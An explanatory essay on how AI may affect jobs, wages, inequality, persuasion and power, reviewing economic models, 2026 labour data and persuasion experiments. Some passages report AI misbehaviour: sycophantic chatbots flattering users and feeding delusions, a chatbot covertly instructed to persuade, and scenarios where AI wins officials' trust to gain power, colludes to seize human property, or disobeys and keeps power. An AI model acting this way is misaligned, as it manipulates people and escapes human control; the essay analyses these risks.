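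These results strongly support Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation of why engineers still have jobs, but they are weaker evidence that AI will never replace engineers. Both studies end before the strongest models of late 2026, and Demirer and colleagues say the bottleneck could ease if AI wrote code that needed less review or did more of the later steps itself. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people will move on to harder decisions as AI takes over simpler ones, and that society can insist on human responsibility even when AI is reliable. The first reply assumes there will always be harder decisions that people make better than AI. The second depends on a choice that some companies might not make unless the law required it.

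Cheaper software could also increase demand for engineers. When farming became more efficient, people ate only a little more, so farms needed far fewer workers. By contrast, demand for software has grown enormously as it has become cheaper to make, and Narayanan and Kapoor see no limit to that demand yet. They cite Federal Reserve economists who found that the number of coding jobs was still growing, but about three percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. Employers seem to be cutting back by hiring fewer people, so new graduates could struggle to find a first job even though hardly any engineers have lost their jobs.

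AI can also destroy jobs at a company that doesn't adopt it. Chegg, which sells homework help, and Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions, both laid off workers as demand for their products collapsed. Narayanan and Kapoor reasonably treat this as different from AI doing the workers' jobs, but it shows a limit to the argument that slow organisations will slow social change, because Chegg's customers could start using AI before Chegg did.

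### The national picture in late 2026

AI's ability to do paid work has grown much faster than its visible effects on the economy. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% at the index's launch in October 2025. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, while two other leading models scored about 21%.

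This index measures capability, so it can't show how many clients have replaced their freelancers. The projects also come with a description of what the client wants, so someone has already decided much of what to do. A client who knows that AI will succeed on 41% of projects still doesn't know which ones, and has to check them all. Even so, a sixteenfold rise in about a year is a good reason not to assume that last year's hiring patterns will continue.

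US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America. This rules out mass unemployment from AI so far, but not damage to particular groups. The official rate leaves out people who have given up looking for work, and it counts a designer who now stacks shelves as employed. The same report showed that hiring had stalled and payrolls had fallen by 6,000 in a month. A monthly change that small could easily be noise, and it has many possible causes besides AI.

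Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 American layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, Fortune reported in December. That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers ordinarily lay off well over a million people a month. The count could be too high, because companies may prefer blaming AI to admitting financial trouble. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey of more than 1,000 executives in which 21% had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI, but only 2% because of AI they had put to use. New York asks companies that announce mass layoffs to tick a box if automation was a reason. By late May 2026, only Nespresso had done so, for 46 of about 25,000 workers.

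The count could also be too low as a measure of lost work, since it leaves out people companies would have hired without AI. Goldman estimates that data centre construction has added 319,000 jobs above the usual trend. These jobs help keep unemployment down, but a graphic designer who loses her job probably can't switch to wiring data centres, and the construction jobs may disappear when the building boom ends.

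Call centre workers are the closest comparison to the insurer's claims clerks. In October 2026 the workforce data firm Revelio Labs reported that call centre employment worldwide was 5.3% below its peak of December 2023, after more than ten years of growth. The decline coincided with the spread of AI chatbots, which suggests but doesn't prove that they caused it. In the Philippines, however, an industry association says that the country's contact centre and business process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025. Revelio also found that in the middle-income countries it studied, half of the call centre workers who left took other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay, a loss that wouldn't show up in unemployment figures.

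The economist Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that building data centres had raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the accompanying stock market boom. The effect is small partly because American companies import most of the equipment. It comes from building AI rather than using it, and investment in power stations in the 1880s similarly came long before electricity made factories more productive. Furman calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". This is partly because the share of work hours that AI saves rose by about a third of a percentage point a year in the surveys. Even if workers had spent all that time producing more, economists would struggle to distinguish the gain from normal fluctuations in productivity.

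### Why slow change so far is weak evidence

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to have small effects at this stage because organisations adapt slowly. People who expect an intelligence explosion also expect small effects at this stage. In *AI 2027*, for example, job losses come late. The surveys and employment figures can't show whether a sudden change is coming, such as recursive self-improvement, which Narayanan accepts could upset his framework.

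The labour economist can roughly estimate how little low unemployment should change her forecast. Suppose she gives a fast transformation by 2032 a 40% chance, and thinks unemployment as low as 4.0% in late 2026 would be 90% likely if that transformation is coming and 95% likely if it isn't. Seeing that rate should then lower her 40% to about 39%. She would learn much more from figures on which the two camps' predictions diverge sooner than they do on unemployment. If software releases began to rise as steeply as lines of code, for instance, people would no longer be the bottleneck even in reviewing and delivering software, and she would need to change her model of the insurer too.

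### What forecasters got wrong about society

Kokotajlo's 2021 story, *What 2026 Looks Like*, is an early test of whether anyone can predict AI's social effects. He wrote it year by year, working out each year's AI from the previous year's. He and his critics agree that it was far more accurate about the technology than about society. For example, he expected AI-driven propaganda and censorship to become so powerful that the internet would divide into separate ideological territories.

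Part of the reason may be that technical progress followed trends he could extend. More computing power and data made models better in fairly regular ways. There was no comparable trend for propaganda, whose effect depends on what governments try, how platforms respond and whether anyone believes it. Many other people also expected AI to manipulate elections, but Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in September 2025 that this had not happened.

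One essay is a small sample, but its mistakes make it hard to trust the later chapters of *AI 2027*, which depend on how presidents, voters and rival governments react. The mistakes also don't support a forecast that society will change slowly, because that is a social prediction too.

Hardly anyone predicted some of AI's largest social effects so far. Many people came to treat chatbots as friends or partners. Others developed or deepened delusions during long conversations with chatbots, which journalists began to call "AI psychosis", though it is not a medical diagnosis. Narayanan and Kapoor connect these cases to sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with and flatter the user. For example, if a man believes his neighbours are sending him coded messages, a sycophantic chatbot might help him decode them, while a friend might tell him the messages aren't real.

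Researchers had expected some kind of harm to mental health. Narayanan and Kapoor discussed addiction to chatbots in their earlier book, *AI Snake Oil*, and such warnings usually drew on experience with social media. But the warnings were too general for anyone to know which harm to look for or how to prevent it.

These effects also came quickly. Someone who wants to confide in a chatbot can start the same evening, even if no employer, hospital or regulator changes anything. Evidence about how slowly insurers reorganise their claims departments helps predict what will happen to clerks' jobs, but it is of very little use for predicting how soon AI might change friendship, homework or what people believe.

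## How the starting assumption changes predictions about society

People who predict what AI will do to society seldom state how capable the AI would have to be. Some of the gloomiest predictions assume only better versions of software that companies already sell, while others make sense only if machines can do everything people do. Four common predictions are that wages will collapse, that people without capital will become a permanent underclass, that AI will sway whole electorates, and that a few people will use it to seize power.

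### A low estimate of the gains from AI

Daron Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in economics, made the best-known low estimate of AI's effect on the economy. He circulated it that year, and a journal later published it as *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025). He multiplied three numbers:

- AI could affect 19.9% of the economy's tasks.
- Companies would find it worth automating 23% of those tasks within ten years.
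- AI would cut the cost of each automated task by 14.4% on average.

0.199 × 0.23 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066

Productivity, meaning how much the economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital, would therefore rise by about 0.66% over ten years. The estimate comes from adding up cost savings across the economy using Hulten's theorem. For example, if an insurer spends 1% of its budget on claims letters and AI makes them 14.4% cheaper, its costs fall by 0.144%.

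Acemoglu took the 23% from a study of computer vision (software that interprets images) and the 14.4% from experiments with early chatbots. He suspected that even 0.66% was too high, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn. When he allowed for harder tasks, his estimate fell below 0.53%.

The formula gives an absurdly low forecast for superintelligence, meaning machines that outperform everyone at everything. If AI can do every task and every task is worth automating, the result is 1 × 1 × 0.144, or 14.4% over ten years. That is about 1.4% a year, which would be good growth over a decade for a rich country.

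One problem is that the 14.4% still describes people using an early chatbot. A better number wouldn't fix the calculation, because the formula holds only for small changes. If the tasks that make up half of all costs become 1% cheaper, productivity rises by about 0.5%, however people respond. If those tasks become 90% cheaper, the formula gives a gain of 45%, but the true gain depends on what people do with the cheap tasks. If the economy needs all tasks in fixed proportions, the cost of producing one unit falls from 1 to 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.55, and productivity rises by 82%. If people can easily use more of the cheap tasks in place of the expensive ones, productivity could rise more than fivefold. Acemoglu's three numbers aren't enough to determine which of these would happen.

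The essay *Contra Acemoglu on AI* argues that Acemoglu claimed to cover all of AI's economic effects but set aside the most important ones, such as faster science. This objection matters a great deal for an estimate of the effects of automated research, but little for an estimate of what chatbots will do to office costs by 2034.

Later figures suggest that Acemoglu's estimate was too low even for ordinary AI. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) applied the same framework with newer studies of what AI can do and how much it saves, and put the gain at 1.5% by 2035. In spring 2026, American workers said AI saved them 2.2% of their hours. If they had used that time to produce more, productivity would already be about 1.3% higher (2.2% times labour's 60% share of output), twice Acemoglu's figure for a whole decade. Even if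 the true gain is smaller, people who think AI is a normal technology should probably now expect gains of a few per cent over ten years rather than less than 1%.

### When wages could fall

An economy can become more productive while wages fall. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models when that would happen. It divides all human work into tiny tasks and ranks them by how much computing a machine would need to do each one. As AI improves, machines can do tasks further up the ranking, while the rest still require a person.

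They also assume that tasks complement one another. Settling an insurance claim takes both reading and judgement, and doing ten times as much reading helps little without more judgement. So as long as some tasks still need people, cheap machines make the people who do them more valuable.

A simplified version of the model has one unit of labour and a fixed number of machines, K, each of which can do as much as one unit of labour at any automated task. If a is the share of tasks that machines can do, and tasks are fairly strong complements (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5), then

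output = 1 ÷ (a²/K + (1 − a)²)

wage = (output × (1 − a))²

until a reaches K/(K + 1). The table gives the results for nine machines per worker.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| 70% | 6.9 | 4.3 |
| 80% | 9.0 | 3.2 |
| 90% | 10.0 | 1.0 |
| 100% | 10.0 | 1.0 |

Automation raises wages at first, because machines make everything else plentiful while human work is scarce. Once about 70% of tasks are automated, displaced workers crowd into the remaining tasks. By 90%, there are more than enough workers for those tasks, so some have to compete with machines, and everyone's wage falls to the cost of having a machine do the same work. Wages are then more than three quarters below their peak, even though a tenth of all tasks still need a person.

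Building more machines would raise the wage. With 99 machines per worker instead of nine, it would be about 30 at 90% automation. Korinek and Suh describe this as a race between automation and the accumulation of capital, and workers do well as long as capital keeps up. But once machines can do everything, the wage in this example is 1 no matter how many machines there are.

Korinek and Suh simulated four scenarios. In the first, tasks get harder without limit and AI automates a steady fraction of what remains, so output and wages keep rising at about the pace of the past century. In the second and third, machines can do every task within twenty years and five years respectively. Growth is about ten times faster, but wages collapse before automation is complete. The fourth starts with a burst of automation, perhaps of office work, which leaves a long tail of tasks that are harder to automate.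 Wages crash, then recover once enough capital has built up. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) explains that wages can therefore decline even if full automation never comes.

A collapse in wages doesn't necessarily mean poverty. If AI also invented better technology, both wages and the returns on machines would rise, but shortages of land or minerals would push wages down further. People could also choose to keep some jobs for humans. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs", giving priests and judges as examples, and find that enough of them could keep wages growing. In the interview *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), economists Alex Imas of Google DeepMind and Philip Trammell of Epoch AI discuss whether the relational sector, where customers want a person rather than just a service, would stay scarce.

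Low unemployment in late 2026 fits the top rows of the table, but doesn't show how far down the table the economy will go, because in this model wages look healthiest shortly before they fall. We most need to find out which tasks will still require people, and we can't learn that from surveys of present wages. Wages could also collapse without superintelligence. Strong AGI with cheap enough robots would be sufficient, and a rapid burst of automation that stopped well short of that might be too.

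### A permanent underclass

If wages fall to almost nothing, people will have to live on what they own or on what others give them. Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel worked out where that could lead in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay from the end of 2025. They started from the French economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality tends to grow without limit because the rich save more and earn higher returns.

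They think Piketty was wrong about the past because, when the rich accumulated more capital, each piece of it earned less and workers became more valuable, which limited inequality. For example, a worker has only two hands, so a third hammer adds less than the first two did. If robots can use the hammers, this correction stops. Robots stay useful as they multiply, and the share of income going to owners of capital rises towards 100%, compared with 20% to 40% historically in rich countries.

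Ownership is already very unequal. About a quarter of Americans have zero or negative net worth. The richest 1% of households own 54% of the publicly traded shares that households hold, and the poorer half own 1%. About half of what the poorer half of Americans own is property, mostly their own homes. Trammell and Patel expect cheap houses to gain little value from automation, because a modest house in Kansas City, for example, isn't useful for building robots.

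The gap could then widen for generations. Trammell and Patel think inequality would get worse because some of the fastest-growing companies are private and accept only large investors. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19% today. Some people instead expect everyone to have equally good AI investment advisers, so that fortunes would grow at the same rate and inequality would stay at today's level. Scott Alexander set out to answer this argument in Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*.

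Suppose one family starts with $10 million that grows by 20% a year, and another starts with $100,000 that grows by 15%. After fifty years, the gap between them has grown from 100 times to 840 times, but the second family has about $108 million, so it belongs to an underclass only in a relative sense. A family that starts with no money has nothing to invest, and if nobody will pay for its work, it depends entirely on charity or the state.

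To stop the spiral, Trammell and Patel propose a steep, progressive tax on capital in every country at once. Capital moves to wherever taxes are lowest, and faster growth would speed this up. An investor with equal amounts in two countries can shift the balance by putting all new investment into one of them. If investments earn 5% a year, it takes around a decade to have twice as much there as in the other. If they earn 100% a year, it takes no more than a year.

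In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) challenges the claims that labour's share of income would go to zero and that only a capital tax could contain inequality. Trammell and Patel have themselves added that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue paid out equally to everyone, would harm growth less, though it wouldn't stop ownership from becoming more concentrated.

### Today's property law in a superintelligent economy

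The most damaging objection is to the assumption that today's property law would still apply. In *AI and the Human Condition*, Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, finds it odd to imagine AI with such fantastic abilities that is still "governed by property laws as commonly understood in 2025". He finds it more realistic that people would lose control of such an AI altogether. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz says the essay assumes that people survive, still own most of the capital and can make sensible decisions about it while machines outthink them, and that everyone respects property claims indefinitely, even claims to whole galaxies. He says the essay's conclusion follows from these assumptions by basic arithmetic.

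Some people think that property would survive. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi argues that AIs that owned property would avoid seizing ours, because that might wreck the capital markets they relied on. People could then live on their investments even if no AI would hire them. Mowshowitz replies that AIs could agree to take human property while respecting one another's, as groups in power have often done to wealthy people who couldn't defend themselves. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), Beren Millidge doubts that people would keep most of the wealth even if they owned all of it at the start.

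Trammell and Patel say they are only exploring what follows from a set of premises, and make no claim about when AGI will come. Thompson's objection doesn't defeat their argument as a conditional claim, but it does defeat it as a forecast for a world of superintelligence, because nobody has shown that courts and share registers would still matter there.

The argument that AI will create a permanent underclass is much more plausible for the stage before superintelligence. If AI did most jobs but still obeyed its owners, judges would go on enforcing property law, and former clerks without savings would be in serious trouble. The hardest part of the prediction to defend is that the underclass would be permanent. Mowshowitz points out that a very small tax could support everyone once the economy was large enough. If output were twenty times today's, a 5% tax would raise as much as the whole economy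 now produces. Trammell and Patel also think redistribution should get easier while democracy lasts, because governments would no longer need to let people keep high incomes to encourage hard work. For the underclass to be permanent, politics would also have to fail, either because voters lost their power or because countries couldn't stop capital from escaping their taxes.

Thompson doubts that there would be much of a problem. He argues that if robots can make everything, everyone can have everything, and that people will still want things from other people, from podcasts to romance. He may be right about what people will want, but those who own nothing would still need someone to give them access to the robots.

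### The 2028 crisis that moved the stock market

Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, written with the investor Alap Shah and published in February 2026, describes a much nearer dystopia. It takes the form of a financial memo from June 2028 explaining how AI's success ruined the economy. The preface calls it "a scenario, not a prediction". In the story, AI agents replace huge numbers of office workers, who stop spending. Companies that lose customers cut costs by buying more AI, and the damage spreads to software firms, payment companies and mortgages. According to Baseline Crypto's newsletter summary, *Is the Global Intelligence Crisis a Crypto Opportunity*, unemployment reaches 10.2% and the S&P 500 share index falls 38% from its 2026 peak.

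The memo drew over 22 million views on X. In *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026), Bloomberg wrote that the week's fall in share prices may have been the first caused partly by "a self-published work of fiction". Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, replied that the real crisis was ignorance of basic macroeconomics, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*.

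The scenario in Citrini and Shah's memo depends on office software that is good enough to replace many workers, employers who adopt it within two years, and governments that react too late. It doesn't require superintelligence or even strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept the memo's assumptions about what the software can do and still reject its dates.

The dates look unlikely. Unemployment would have to rise by 6.2 points in 19 months, from 4.0% in November 2026. During the financial crisis, it took 22 months to rise by five points, from 5.0% to 10.0%. AI would therefore have to raise unemployment faster than the worst recession in decades did, and start almost immediately.

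The economic effect is less clear-cut than either side suggested. Money that companies save on wages goes to owners as profit or to customers through lower prices, but the recipients may spend less of it than workers would have. Suppose $1 trillion a year shifts from workers, who would have spent 90 cents of each dollar, to owners who spend or invest 50 cents. Total spending would fall by $400 billion, a little over 1% of the American economy. That could start a recession, though a central bank could respond by cutting interest rates and a government by sending people money. If the owners instead put all their gains into new data centres and factories, total spending would rise.

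Workers lose out in both Citrini's crash and Trammell and Patel's boom, but the two scenarios can't both describe 2028, even if each is convincing on its own. In Citrini's, the owners' money sits idle and the economy shrinks, while in Trammell and Patel's, the owners keep investing and the economy grows enormously.

### Mass persuasion

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor made the unusually testable prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest, particularly if the trained people worked in teams and had simple automated tools. They also ruled out in advance experiments that test whether people will agree with a claim, since they lose nothing by agreeing, or give a bonus to charity, since people often do that willingly.

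Two experiments in 2026 came close to testing the prediction. The first, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

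| Human persuaders | AI's lead, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a tournament of 1,154 people | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching against the AI | 4.1 |
| Coached debaters, with the AI held to human speed and length | 0.0 |

The AI's speed and reply length, shown in the last row, explain most of the other differences. The AI wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its messages, it lost its lead. For both people and AI, persuasiveness rose with the number of checkable claims in a conversation, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. Participants could barely tell which persuaders were making things up.

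Hackenburg and his colleagues also measured behaviour. They gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any of it to Save the Children after a conversation with either an AI or a canvasser from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity. Conversations with canvassers raised donations by about 7 pence per person, and conversations with the AI by about 21 pence, compared with a conversation about something else.

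Most of the effect on opinions wore off. Among people the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, a remaining effect that could be due to chance. After four and a half months, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

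The other experiment tested whether AI can persuade people who didn't come to it for an argument. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball, and people noticed at once. A company could try something subtler. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 people to use it. For eight weeks, some used a version secretly instructed to argue against participants' views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an ordinary version and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

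The open conversation moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, while eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved them by 0.034, about a tenth as much. Measured as votes on a payment of $1,500 a month, the shifts were 21 percentage points for the open conversation and 1 point for the hidden persuasion, and the 1-point shift could easily be due to chance. The effect of the hidden persuasion is about as large as the effect campaign advertisements have on how much voters like a candidate.

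The chatbot had few opportunities to bring up basic income. It mentioned the subject in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw a mention, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. This only partly explains why the chatbot persuaded so little. The estimated effect on people who did receive the arguments was only 0.068 standard deviations, and people with more openings for the subject were no more persuaded. A passing remark is evidently much less persuasive than a long argument. Users of the secretly persuasive version also found it more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

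Velez and his colleagues probably made persuasion easier than usual by choosing an issue on which few people have firm views and paying participants to use the chatbot often. But they told the chatbot to be restrained and changed only its instructions. A company that trained a model to persuade, or gave it slanted sources, might have a larger effect.

Neither experiment tested what Narayanan and Kapoor predicted, because changing an opinion requires no sacrifice and a £1 bonus is the kind of donation Narayanan and Kapoor had ruled out. The debaters also worked alone, without software to help them write faster. So the prediction still stands, but the reasoning behind it looks weaker. They thought that people were already near the limit of persuasion and that speed gives machines a useful advantage in only a few areas, but in text conversations speed seems to account for nearly all of the AI's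 lead. A fair test would have to measure something people regret, such as money lost to fraud, and compare AI with skilled human swindlers, which would be difficult to do ethically.

There is still little sign of mass persuasion by AI outside experiments. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, and *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (CBS News, 2026) reports that campaigns in the midterm elections were trying AI text messages, sometimes to persuade. But *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) found no evidence that the abilities measured in studies had carried over into the real world. Unlike an advertisement, a chatbot reaches only people who start a conversation with it.

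Superintelligence might not make each argument much more convincing, since people can read only so many facts in 14 minutes. It could matter more by having more chances to persuade them. An AI that runs somebody's news feed and acts as their closest friend could influence them all day. It might not even need to persuade the public. In *AI 2027*, the AI gains power by winning the trust of officials who consult it constantly. Evidence that ordinary users rarely discuss politics with a chatbot doesn't rule out this kind of influence over officials.

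### Surveillance now, and seizures of power later

Warnings that AI will concentrate power often don't distinguish watching people from forcing them to obey. Present AI can already do much of the watching, so that part of the prediction doesn't depend on any assumption about AGI. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, employed about 91,000 people to watch a population of roughly 16 million, or one for every 180. Much of their work was listening to calls, opening letters and sorting reports. Software can now transcribe, translate and search such material at very little cost, so a government with access to phone records and cameras can watch far more people with far fewer staff.

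A ruler who knows exactly who opposes him still needs people willing to arrest or shoot them. The East German government fell despite its extensive surveillance. On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig. The authorities knew the march was coming and had armed forces ready, but the forces stood aside.

A group seizing power against the wishes of most of the population would need machines that could replace those people. Today's armed drones depend on people to build, repair, load and launch them, and any of those people can refuse. A new regime would also need people to collect taxes, run courts and keep the electricity on. Replacing all of them would take something close to strong AGI, along with many robots.

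The danger could begin earlier than that, because a coup doesn't require a whole army. Plotters have often succeeded with a few loyal units while everyone else waited to see who would win. If machines could replace those units, the plotters would no longer have to find soldiers willing to join them. How soon this becomes possible depends on what armies buy and who can give the machines orders, as well as on how capable the best models are.

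Companies that control AI could also gain power by influencing public debate. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if everyone campaigns with the same few models, the suppliers can tilt the debate by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Current AI is good enough for this, but it would be hard to do secretly because, as Velez and colleagues note, outsiders could regularly ask a chatbot the same questions and see whether its answers change. Outsiders could not run a similar check on a private army of robots until it was too late.

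Kulveit and colleagues fear that people would gradually lose influence once governments no longer needed their work. Trammell and Patel are more hopeful. They suggest that power can come from the ability to cause destruction as well as from being needed for production, and that ordinary people may keep enough of it to demand a say. They compare this to going to the gym after machines have taken over physical work. Jan Kulveit replied that most such threats, such as engineered viruses, endanger people far more than a state that runs on machines, and would give the state a reason to want fewer citizens at large. His argument is stronger, because being useful to rulers protects a population much better than being dangerous to them.

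A company or government that had superintelligence a few months before anyone else might overwhelm rivals who still relied on human officers and engineers. But the people seizing power would also need the superintelligence to obey them. If it didn't, the AI would end up with the power, and it would matter little which people had planned to take it.

| Prediction | What it has to assume | Evidence by late 2026 | What superintelligence would change |
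|---|---|---|---|
| Wages collapse | Machines can do nearly every task, or automation outruns investment in new capital | Low unemployment and modest time savings, which are also what we would expect before a collapse | Few tasks would need people unless customers or laws insisted, though better technology could still raise incomes |
| People without capital become a permanent underclass | Work loses nearly all its value, property rights last for generations, and redistribution fails | Wealth is very unequal, but most income still comes from work | Today's owners might lose their capital too |
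| AI persuades whole electorates | Persuasive AI reaches people often and holds their attention | AI beats experts in arranged conversations, but hidden persuasion barely moved opinions in eight weeks | AI might create its own opportunities, or need to persuade only a few officials |
| A small group seizes power | Machines can replace enough soldiers and officials to make refusal harmless | Surveillance is cheap, but armies and governments still depend on people | A short lead could be decisive, and the AI might keep the power for itself |

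## What a sound argument about AI's social effects must do

A prediction about wages or elections can fail even when every fact in it is true, because the mistake is often in how the facts connect. People make the same few mistakes whether they expect superintelligence or think the idea is silly. Seven standards catch most of them:

1. Say how capable the AI is, and by what date. Otherwise two people can argue for an hour about different machines.
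2. Don't let "if" turn into "when", or readers will take a possibility for a fact.
3. Treat "AI stays as it is" as an assumption that needs defending. People who leave it unstated often think they have made no forecast at all.
4. Keep the AI's abilities the same from one step to the next, so that it isn't superhuman in one paragraph and ordinary in the next.
5. Work out how likely the whole story is. Ten convincing steps can add up to an unlikely story.
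6. Check that a test measures what the conclusion needs. A high exam score, for example, may show little about a job.
7. Name observations that would change the conclusion. Without them, people can fit any news to the view they already hold.

### When "if" turns into "when"

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann described the second mistake in *If and Then* (2007), when people were making bold promises about nanotechnology and human enhancement. He observed that many of their arguments start with a technology that might be possible and end with a consequence that needs attention now. They drop the "if" along the way, and "an imagined future overwhelms the present".

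One of Nordmann's examples is about immortality. If doctors could stop ageing, we would have to ask whether refusing somebody the treatment was murder. People can then easily start calling anyone who questions the research today an accomplice to murder, though nobody knows whether the treatment is possible. Another example begins with a real trend. In 2002, paralysed patients could send a computer 2 bits a minute through a brain interface, and four years later they could send 40. Workshop notes suggested that, at a similar rate of progress, patients might communicate as fast as natural speech by 2020. Nordmann objected that the patients were spelling out words by concentrating hard, and that no trend led from there to a machine that could pick up thoughts.

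Forecasts about AI can also lose their conditions when people repeat them. Suppose a think tank writes that most office jobs will be gone by 2032 if companies deploy strong AGI by 2030, and gives that condition a 20% chance. A minister reads the summary and asks how the country will pay for pensions when the office jobs go. The minister is now treating a 20% chance as a certainty, without any new evidence. Sceptics can drop a condition too. Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by less than 1% in ten years is based on the assumption that AI saves about as much on each task as early chatbots did, and people who quote only the number leave that out.

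Forecasters sometimes leave unclear what their forecasts assume. In mid-2026 the AI Futures Project acknowledged that it hadn't been clear whether its dates were for the real world or for a world in which nobody slows AI down. Its documents implied the real world, but some of its forecasters had been assuming no slowdown. The dates now explicitly assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. This is clearer, but a missed date wouldn't prove the forecast wrong if governments had imposed a pause.

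Nordmann contrasted speculation about enhancement with the debate on global warming, in which people first checked whether the trend was real and then asked what could slow it. He also thought that ethical concern was scarce and shouldn't be used on futures that people had no reason to believe in. But even critics of speculative ethics accept that some responsible speculation is essential, according to *Ethics Readiness of Technology* (2025). The philosopher Armin Grunwald thinks it has a place as long as writers make clear what kind of knowledge it rests on. This seems right, because an unlikely event can deserve attention if it would be bad enough. For example, a city can build defences against a flood that it expects once in two hundred years without telling residents that one is imminent.

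### Present-day AI as an assumption

Nordmann's paper also contains an early example of the dispute about advanced AI. Bostrom had written that any scenario for 2050 without human-level AI "is making a big assumption that could well turn out to be false". Nordmann thought this reversed the burden of proof. He compared Bostrom's reasoning to that of creationists who want equal treatment for their doctrine because biologists can't offer absolute proof of evolution. He expected people who warn about intelligent machines to produce evidence, just as people who warn about global warming have to.

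Being unsure about two possibilities doesn't make them equally likely. Williams starts from a similar principle, that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, and the superintelligence view predicts the largest and fastest transformation in history. But this principle only gives an analyst a starting point. In 2007 Nordmann could reasonably call human-level AI "incredible". Since then AI has advanced enormously, and most forecasters have underestimated its progress, so anyone who describes 2050 without human-level AI now has to argue for that assumption.

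People can't avoid the question of when AGI will arrive by ignoring it. In the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, Lifland gives the example of someone deciding whether to go to law school, which costs a lot at first and pays off over a whole career. A student who enrols because she ignores speculation about AGI is acting as though it is far away. If she instead avoids every costly commitment because the future is so uncertain, she is acting as though it could be near. Either choice may be sensible, but both rely on an assumption about its timing.

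Researchers who study present harms make a similar assumption when they give advice about the future. If an audit finds that a claims-processing system wrongly rejects people from one neighbourhood, that is solid evidence about that system. But if a regulator uses the audit to write rules that will last until 2032, someone has to explain why the systems used in 2032 will fail in the same way.

### The same AI in every step

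A sound argument must keep the AI's assumed abilities consistent, but some stories about the future change them to suit the plot. The prediction of a permanent underclass has this problem if it assumes machines that can outthink everyone but never challenge today's property law.

People who expect slow change can make the same mistake. An economist might assume AI that can do everything a claims manager does, then allow the insurer twenty years to reorganise, without considering that the AI could help with the reorganisation. A critic of AI might say that chatbots are too unreliable for real work and also that they will destroy millions of jobs. Both statements could be true, because managers sometimes buy bad software. But then the prediction depends on managers' mistakes, and the critic should explain why companies that make them wouldn't lose customers to competitors.

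An argument can be about an AI with uneven abilities, such as one that beats experts on benchmark tests but can't reliably book a flight, provided the AI has the same strengths and weaknesses throughout the argument.

### How likely a detailed story is

Each step that a story needs makes the whole story less likely. If ten independent steps each have an 80% chance of happening, the chance that all ten happen is

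0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

or about 11%. A reader could correctly find every step convincing and still be wrong, about nine times in ten, to expect the ending.

People who write scenarios have two good replies. One is that the steps are seldom independent. If AI research turns out to be easy to automate, several later steps become more likely together. Suppose there is a three in four chance that AI progress is easy, in which case each step has a 95% chance, and a one in four chance that it is hard, in which case each step has a 35% chance. Each step still has an 80% chance overall, but the chance of all ten is now

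0.75 × 0.95¹⁰ + 0.25 × 0.35¹⁰ ≈ 0.45

or four times as high as before. A critic who wants to multiply probabilities should therefore ask how likely each step is once the earlier ones have happened.

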